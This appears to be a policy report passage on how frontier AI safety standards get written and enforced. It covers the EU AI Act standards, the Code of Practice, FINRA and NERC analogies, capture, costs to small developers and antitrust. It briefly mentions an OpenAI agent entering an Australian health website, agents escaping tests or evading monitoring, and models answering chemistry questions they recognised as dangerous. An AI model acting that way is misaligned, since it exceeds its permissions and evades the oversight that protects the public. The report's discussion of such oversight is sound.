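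The number of evaluations shows that the centre can test models regularly, but not how many models it found dangerous or what would have counted as dangerous. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that the centre needed to publish what it was testing for as well as who it was testing with. It has since published less. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

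Testing together is also much easier than writing a standard together. A test concerns one company, which can keep the findings private and choose its own remedy. A standard has to work for rivals with different systems, and someone has to set a pass mark that may delay one company's product but not another's. OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the government separately, so we can learn little from their experience about whether they could agree on a pass mark with Google and a group of officials.

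A company can also withdraw its cooperation. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. At first, only selected American organisations could use the model. British officials can still test it later, but their findings will come too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. A standard that relied on testing before release would need a law or contract requiring developers to provide the model.

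However, the tests have produced material for standards. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic describe could be the starting point for a standard on what developers must give outside testers. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST, the NSA and CISA drew on the centre's experience of running secure tests of frontier models when they wrote their October practices on AI incidents. According to National Law Review, the practices include using independent external auditors and starting or resuming a training run only once the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment.

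Companies could only comment on those practices, but they have had a bigger role in making tests. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time. The best reached roughly 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. A regulator could use these results, but someone would still have to decide how good at dangerous chemistry a model can be before its developer must add safeguards.

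### How a European standard gets legal force

The European Union has an established procedure for giving legal force to standards that private bodies write. It uses it for the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. These requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but the Act leaves engineers to work out what that means for a particular product.

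The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a request that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC accepted a request on AI in May 2023 and gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to draft the standards, and many of these experts work for companies. When a draft is ready, the national bodies gather comments on it and vote, in a stage called the enquiry. The committee then normally revises the text and puts it to a second, formal vote.

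The European Commission has no vote in the committee, but it decides whether the finished standard has legal effect. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that its staff compare the standard with the Act and, if they are satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette. The standard is jointly written only in the loose sense that officials approve a text they did not draft.

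Once the reference appears, anyone who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the cited standard on quality management, the authorities must start by assuming that it meets the Act's requirements on quality management. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. An authority can still challenge the presumption with evidence that something is wrong, and the presumption covers only the parts of the Act that the standard deals with.

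That quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete the process for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 requires developers to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. The cybersecurity requirement is in Article 15, so following EN 18286 does not give a company any presumption that its product resists attack.

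### Why the standards were late

EN 18286 took effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The original deadline for the whole set of standards was April 2025. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission adopted a new request in the second quarter of 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026. The first rules for high-risk systems were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to read the standards and change their products even if the committee had met the new deadline.

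Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards organisations' limited resources, and a timetable that was tight from the start. JTC 21 also had to reach consensus as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. It could not simply adopt existing international standards, because they did not cover some of the AI Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

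In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. If a draft passed the enquiry vote, they would skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version of the standard, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern was reasonable, because if a comment identifies a real mistake, companies may lawfully follow the mistaken text until the next version comes out. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. They adopted EN 18286 nine months later.

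The EU then changed the law to give the committee more time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The amending text on EUR-Lex refers to the delayed preparation of standards. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

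The Commission first proposed starting the rules once the standards and other support were ready, with a fixed date only as a backstop. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates alone. This was probably wise, because if a law waits for a standard, a company that dislikes the law can delay it by raising objections in the standards committee. But late standards have already delayed the rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products, so companies may not believe that the new dates are final.

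### The Code of Practice

The EU used a quicker method for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act places separate duties on their developers and provides for a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write the code. Around 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government commented on successive drafts but did not vote on the text. The developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

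The Code took less than ten months to draft, from the end of September 2024 to 10 July 2025, though it was finished about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The chairs could hear an argument between a developer and a campaign group and then settle it themselves, whereas JTC 21 had to keep working until its members broadly agreed. The Code was also easier to write because it applies to a small number of companies and leaves them considerable freedom to choose their own methods, while the standards have to suit thousands of different products and be precise enough for someone to check.

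The Code's safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the most capable models. A developer who signs it must specify which kinds of attacker its security should withstand, including criminals and its own employees, and protect unreleased model weights accordingly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents, while the voluntary Code that explains it requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack.

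More than 20 companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act. Signatories can use the Code as evidence that they comply, and the Commission and the member states have accepted it as adequate for that purpose, but signing does not give them a presumption of conformity.

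The drawback of this method for everyone except the chairs is that a participant could comment carefully on each draft, see no trace of those comments in the final text, and have no vote against it. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the developers' workshops gave them better access than civil society had. The developers could reply that they would have to follow the Code, and that the chairs needed to know whether its measures would work. Both points are true, and appointing independent writers does not solve the problem, because the writers still have to decide whom to listen to.

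### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Legislators can make a standard compulsory by naming it in a law and requiring people to follow it, as they often do for electrical wiring and fire safety. The EU's presumption of conformity is a milder version, and California's approach is milder still. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't specify which standards, and a company could presumably explain why it uses very few.

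But SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's own promise something like a regulation for that company. SAFA would have no legal authority of its own, but if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote its standards into their published frameworks, California could penalise them for breaking those standards. California could not force Meta to adopt the standards in the same way, and each company could later change its framework if it published the change and its reasons.

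A government can also put a standard into its contracts. NIST's SP 800-171, a catalogue of measures for protecting sensitive information, is only guidance for most organisations, but defence contractors who handle such information are required by contract to follow it. In the defence policy act for 2026, Congress began to do the same for AI by instructing the Department of Defense to write cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into contracts. Purchasing is quicker than regulation, since nobody has a right to a government contract. But it works badly on developers that don't want government contracts, such as a foreign company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, and it is weaker when only two or three companies sell what the government needs.

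Governments can reward companies for following a standard by protecting them from lawsuits. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which is in force, bans certain harmful uses of AI. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The 2025 version of a California bill, SB 813, went much further. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

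Supporters of this kind of protection argue that companies will invest more in safety if they know in advance what a court will accept. Without the protection, a company that follows the best available standard may still lose a lawsuit after a jury hears what it could have done differently. The objection is that if the standard turns out to be too weak, the company is protected and the injured person, who had no part in writing it, may get nothing. Ordinary negligence law is a reasonable middle course, because a court can treat a company's use of a recognised standard as evidence that it took care and still find against it if the standard was plainly inadequate.

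Compulsory audits give force to a standard because an auditor needs something to check against. The EU AI Act uses this approach for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A developer that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards may carry out its own conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the requirements). The standards are voluntary, but a developer that doesn't apply them, or can't because they don't exist yet, must spend time and money having an approved outside body do the assessment.

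The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let people report auditors for misconduct. It did not require any company to have an audit. By contrast, the American companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but no law sets out who is qualified to be one.

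### Australia's plan

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would combine several of these methods in a single law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
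- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government calls the scheme the Australian AI Standards, although these would be legal obligations rather than standards in the usual sense.

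On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations of its review of the June incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health website. The government accepted the recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting deadlines for AI incidents. The incident probably explains why the plan is broader than a rule about releasing models. Security controls that apply "across all stages of development" would cover an agent that escapes during a test.

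The announcement included no draft bill or starting date. The government has not defined a frontier AI company, an incident or "rapidly", and it has not explained what access an independent evaluator would get. Standards usually supply these details. If Australia writes its own standards, companies may face another set of requirements that differs slightly from the others. If it refers to standards written elsewhere, Australian law will partly depend on committees in which Australia has one vote or none.

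Another unsettled point is whether a company's own reports could be used to punish it. A parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers about an incident. The government did not mention these protections in its announcement, but it accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. Such protections would encourage companies to report early, but they would have to be narrow. Otherwise, a company could avoid punishment by confessing just before the regulator found out.

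### Whether these routes hand lawmaking to private bodies

When a law refers to a privately written standard, unelected people decide much of what the law requires, and many of them work for the companies that must obey it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act gives developers extensive discretion, and that industry's part in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. The presumption of conformity makes this more serious, because few companies will pay lawyers to defend their own method when they can follow a cited standard. In 2016, the EU's highest court held in the *James Elliott* case that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

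American courts have dealt with the same worry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A body like FINRA, most of whose rules need SEC approval, is much closer to the 1940 scheme. A law that required developers to follow whatever SAFA decided would be closer to the law struck down in 1936.

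The usual reply to the objection is that officials can still reject a text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each AI standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the Act. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate. On paper this is a strong answer, because public officials who answer to elected politicians decide whether the private body's text has any legal effect.

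In practice, rejecting a standard is difficult. When JTC 21 missed its deadlines, the Commission proposed postponing the law instead of writing its own specifications to replace the missing standards. Postponement may have been sensible, since the Commission would have needed many of the same experts and might have taken just as long. But it suggests that officials who depend on a committee for the text will find it hard to reject what the committee produces. If they reject a mediocre standard, companies will complain that they have nothing to follow, and officials will face pressure to delay the law again.

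Officials also need the knowledge to judge what they receive. The American centre, an obvious choice to review standards for frontier models, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to AP. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. AP also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. A reviewer with few staff and uncertain independence would probably approve most of what companies sent it.

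AI standards need frequent revision, which also makes it harder to write them into law. A law can refer to a particular edition of a standard or to the latest edition. American federal agencies can normally incorporate only a particular edition into their regulations, so that a private body can't change the law by revising its standard. For AI, this could leave companies legally bound to an outdated test. Referring to the latest edition solves that problem, but officials may never examine the text that people have to obey. A compromise would be to let each new edition take effect after a set period, such as 60 days, unless officials object. That would keep the standard current, but officials would need to read each new edition for the review to work.

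Government drafting does not guarantee proper checks either. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the work, since their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money. Officials would still make the final decision. The same centres could review a standard written by SAFA or JTC 21. A government could reject a bad standard much more easily if it had their advice and a rough text of its own in reserve.

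## How funding, voting and competition shape a standard

Officials who review a finished standard usually see the text but not the arguments that produced it. By then a company may have chosen the questions the committee considered, supplied most of its experts, paid its bills, recruited voters or offered jobs to its staff. When such methods lead a rule-making body to favour the businesses it should be governing, this is usually called capture. Every method has documented cases, mostly from outside AI, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

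### From the agenda to the vote

In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, an American boiler-parts company, used a safety code against a competitor by influencing how the code was interpreted, without changing its text. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the code, and most states had made it law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off the fuel when a boiler runs low on water, and a small rival, Hydrolevel, had started selling a version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking ASME about devices with a delay, and the chairman then drafted the reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

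The Supreme Court held ASME liable in 1982, and the case is strong evidence of agenda control because the facts come from a trial record. A body for frontier AI would also have to interpret its own standards. For instance, it might have to decide whether a developer that publishes its weights can meet a requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, and the wording of that question could influence the decision as much as the standard itself.

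Companies can also influence a standard by sending people to help draft it. Drafting takes years of meetings, and most experts attend because an employer pays them to. Early in 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members it identified on JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, worked for companies or consultancies. This is weak evidence of capture, because it doesn't show which passages those members changed, and a company's engineer may be the only person on the committee who knows whether a requirement is feasible.

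Votes are easier to trace. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic conduit (tubing that protects electrical wires) in its widely adopted electrical code. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote no. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel conduit maker immunity from American antitrust law, which protects competition. The evidence is again strong, and with a margin of four votes, the recruits almost certainly decided the result.

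The evidence on staff who move between regulator and industry is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who later took jobs at companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues looked at lawyers at the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and found that those who left for firms defending companies against the SEC had, on average, pursued their cases harder. Lawyers may get better jobs by showing that they are tough opponents, while analysts have more to gain by rating a prospective employer generously.

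Keeping out everyone with an industry background also has a drawback. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the American AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A waiting period before officials can join companies they have tested would probably do more good than a ban on hiring from companies, since the studies suggest that officials' next jobs matter more than their previous ones.

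### Who pays

Companies sometimes hope that paying for a standard will give them access to the process of writing it. In 2001 the trustees of the body that writes international accounting standards asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. In an email that a US Senate committee later released, Enron's auditor reported that Enron wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access to the process. The email is good evidence that Enron wanted access, but not that donors got it. After Enron collapsed, Congress funded the separate body that writes American accounting standards through a compulsory levy on listed companies, so that it no longer had to ask them for donations.

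Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies paying for their own evaluations with the credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors paid for these grades until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, which created something close to an experiment on funding. Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap in a 2012 study that compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying it. Once it charged borrowers, its ratings rose to match, and the increase was concentrated among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest.

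The agencies then gave their top grade, triple-A, to many securities backed by risky mortgages. The US government's inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, but funding also contributed, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. An AI developer that hires its own auditor, as six companies have agreed to do under the voluntary White House accord, can likewise replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

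### FINRA's record

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, is also paid by its industry, and it relies on its board to limit the conflict of interest. Ten seats go to industry governors. Brokerage firms elect seven of them: three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. Public governors must outnumber industry governors and cannot have significant business ties to brokers. However, under the by-laws, a past job makes someone an industry governor only if they held it within the last year, so a former broker can in principle become a public governor fairly soon. Nguyen and colleagues report concern about "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public members gradually pull a board away from public priorities.

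The board's composition is also a poor guide to how strictly FINRA treats its members. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has argued that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it used public records of complaints and violations.

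The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the SEC's supervision of FINRA in 2012 and found that the SEC had given little or no attention to FINRA's governance and executive pay. FINRA also had no process for checking whether its existing rules worked, though it later introduced one. The gaps in the SEC's supervision matter for AI because supporters of a FINRA-style body point to the federal supervisor as the safeguard.

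FINRA's record supports the criticism that a public majority on the board doesn't guarantee strict enforcement, but it doesn't show that a government agency would have done better with the same firms. FINRA and its predecessor, which inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage, missed his enormous investment fraud for years, and so did the SEC, despite detailed complaints.

### NERC and the electricity grid

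The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also relies heavily on its industry, but has a better record. It writes standards for keeping the power grid running and protecting it from attack. For almost four decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several NERC standards. In 2005 Congress passed a law making compliance compulsory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

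Companies still help draft NERC's standards and vote on them. The voters belong to ten segments, including generators, owners of transmission lines, large and small customers, and regulators. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority after NERC weights the votes by segment, so recruiting 230 people to one segment would achieve much less than it did in the conduit case. The trustees who adopt the finished standard have no ties to the companies it governs. The standard then needs approval from FERC, which can send it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject.

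FERC used that power after gunmen shot at transformers in a Californian substation in April 2013. In March 2014 it gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. JTC 21 took years to produce its first AI standard, although the comparison is a little unfair because the grid's engineers already knew what protecting a substation involved.

NERC was much slower when FERC didn't insist. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, NERC relied on voluntary guidance about preparing power stations for winter. A winter storm in February 2021 left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas without power, and over 200 people died. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards six months later.

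The most important difference between NERC and the rating agencies is probably that power companies can't choose a more lenient body or withhold NERC's funding, because electricity customers pay for it through charges that FERC approves. FERC can also demand a standard that the industry doesn't want. Another difference is that power companies have a direct interest in one another's precautions, because they share a grid and one company's mistake can black out its neighbours. This would be hard to copy in AI, where developers share some of the damage from a rival's accident, particularly to their reputation, but may also gain its customers.

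### When a government weakens a standard

A government can also have reasons to want a weak security standard, because its intelligence agencies break into other people's computers as well as protecting their own country's. In 2006 NIST published a standard that NSA staff had helped to write. It included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends. The next year two Microsoft researchers warned that whoever designed the method could have built in a secret way to predict its output, but NIST kept the method in the standard.

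In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. That month NIST advised people to stop using the method, which it later withdrew. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody seriously disputes the mathematical evidence that a back door was possible. There is also strong evidence that the NSA planted one, but it is less direct because the agency has never publicly admitted doing so.

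NIST asked a panel of outside experts what had gone wrong. In 2014 the panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST adopted new rules in 2016 on openness, balance and recording who contributed to a standard. It also held an open competition to choose encryption methods that could resist future quantum computers, publishing 69 candidates and inviting anyone to attack them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer, two years before NIST issued the first finished standards.

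Standards for frontier AI can borrow only part of this method, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and some tests would reveal how to do the dangerous thing they measure. But a standards body can keep its test questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the reasons for choosing it and the names of everyone who contributed. Outsiders get none of this information about the NSA's classified benchmark under the June executive order. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group with security clearances use intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but would not let the government write them.

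### Separating three jobs

Vinh Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so two of the three people behind this design have seen the government's side of the problem. With Kat Duffy, they propose dividing a FINRA-style body into three parts with separate organisations and budgets:

- One organisation would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. It could accept no money from AI companies.
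- AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, meaning the software and equipment that evaluators use. An engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops common AI benchmarks, could build it.
- Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, might do this with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

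Nguyen and colleagues also propose a single multi-year agreement covering a company's funding and its promise of access to models, including unreleased models it uses internally. The company could then not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Without guaranteed access, even an evaluator that receives no money has a reason to be lenient, because the company decides whether to let it see the next model.

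The separation would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, since companies would not be paying the people who set their requirements. Companies might still influence the specifications less obviously, through the testing equipment their engineers build. That equipment affects what anyone can measure easily, and specification writers will tend to require things that can be measured. If the equipment was excellent at testing chemistry questions but poor at testing whether an agent evades monitoring, the specifications could develop the same imbalance without any payment to their writers.

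Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. Congress could provide it, but the American testing centre's small budget is not encouraging, and an annual grant would give influence to politicians instead of companies. Foundations could also provide it, but some of the largest donors to AI safety research, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A compulsory levy on developers would break the rule against industry money, but it might still be the best choice, because NERC's experience suggests that such money does less harm when the payer can't withhold it.

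Money would not immediately solve the shortage of expertise. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, and that the people able to do so increasingly work for companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testing has limited value if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Under the three-part design, engineers on loan from companies would build the infrastructure, and scholarships that require a period of service would bring new people into evaluation. Rules on conflicts of interest would aim to stop people from using evaluation jobs as a short route to frontier companies. The scholarships would take years to produce experienced evaluators, so the independent bodies would probably have to recruit from the companies at first.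 Nguyen and colleagues want these bodies to admit that their first results are provisional.

### What a standard costs a small developer

Even a standard written in good faith can favour large companies if much of its cost is fixed. Suppose a security standard costs every developer $5 million a year for staff, testing and an audit, plus 0.1% of revenue for measures that grow with the business. A developer with $20 billion in revenue pays $25 million, or about 0.13% of its revenue. A developer with $40 million in revenue pays slightly over $5 million, which is more than 12% of its revenue. The smaller developer may have to give up over a cost that is about a fifth of what the larger one can easily absorb.

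Europe's privacy law gives some evidence for the worry that rules help large companies, though the advantage doesn't necessarily last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising.

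AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the companies that signed the White House accord already have the internal teams and board oversight it describes, while smaller developers would face the full cost of creating them if Congress made the accord law. According to 李, some people in the industry similarly fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who might also find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

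Exempting small companies isn't a full answer, because a model stolen from a company with 50 employees is just as dangerous. A threshold based on what a model can do, as Hassabis proposes, matches the risk better. But a small developer would then face the whole fixed cost as soon as it built a model good enough to compete. Shared tools could reduce that cost. In the invented example, cutting the fixed cost to $1 million would reduce the small developer's total cost to 2.6% of revenue. A speaker at an event described in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* similarly argued that open standards bodies such as ISO and MLCommons spare small firms from designing their own risk-management systems.

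### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks the large American developers want to be a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies both writing the rules and deciding how fast AI progresses. He published it on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of development.

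One of Gomez's precedents is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the SEC officially recognised three agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. It recognised four more over the next 25 years, which Gomez leaves out, but they disappeared through mergers, leaving three again. The lack of published criteria was still a real barrier to new agencies. His other precedent is a 1985 exemption from European competition law. Car manufacturers had argued that they should control who could sell and service vehicles because vehicles were complex and safety-critical. The European Commission replaced the exemption with stricter rules in 2002.

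Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in weakening any rules they write, but that doesn't make him wrong. As an alternative, he wants the public and governments to find the solutions and consult industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) is less hostile to the companies and recommends accepting their offer to develop common standards, as long as governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

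Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

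Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law with the Department of Justice, was also doubtful. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the regulation would keep new competitors out. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had described competition between model developers as healthy and had worried more about monopolies in chips and energy. If he was right that this competition is healthy, an agreement to slow down would sacrifice some of its benefits.

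### What the companies can do without a waiver

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. His position is reasonable for much of what a standards body does. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies did it properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover weaknesses in models, incident reports and methods of defence. Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Department of Justice and request a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it.

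Standards bodies also have some protection from antitrust law. Under a 2004 law, a court must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against the harm to competition (the "rule of reason") instead of condemning the work automatically. A body that notifies the authorities in advance also avoids the triple damages that antitrust law normally allows. The 2004 law protects the body but not the companies that take part. It also calls for openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, so a SAFA that three companies controlled might not qualify.

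The antitrust risk is greater when companies agree on when to release a model than when they agree on how to test it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If the agreement had no other purpose, it would be automatically illegal, and good intentions would probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. An agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own release dates would carry much less legal risk. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are already negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models, under which neither would keep the other's data.

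A compulsory pass mark falls in between, because it can delay a product without the companies agreeing on a release date. The antitrust specialists quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly oppose an exemption but would welcome official guidance. One thinks a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another points to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that limit competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so their answers are informed opinions rather than a survey.

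Guidance can't stop private lawsuits. By 21 September someone had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development and might have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The allegation is not evidence of an agreement, but defending the case will cost the companies money even if they win.

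Government supervision can give a standards body more protection from antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed a claim against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off a broker's direct lines to exchange members, partly because no agency could review the decision. In 1975 it rejected a claim over the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. Hassabis's body might have had similar protection if Congress had created a federal supervisor for it. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so its defence would be weaker if a competitor sued over a standard that kept its model off the market.

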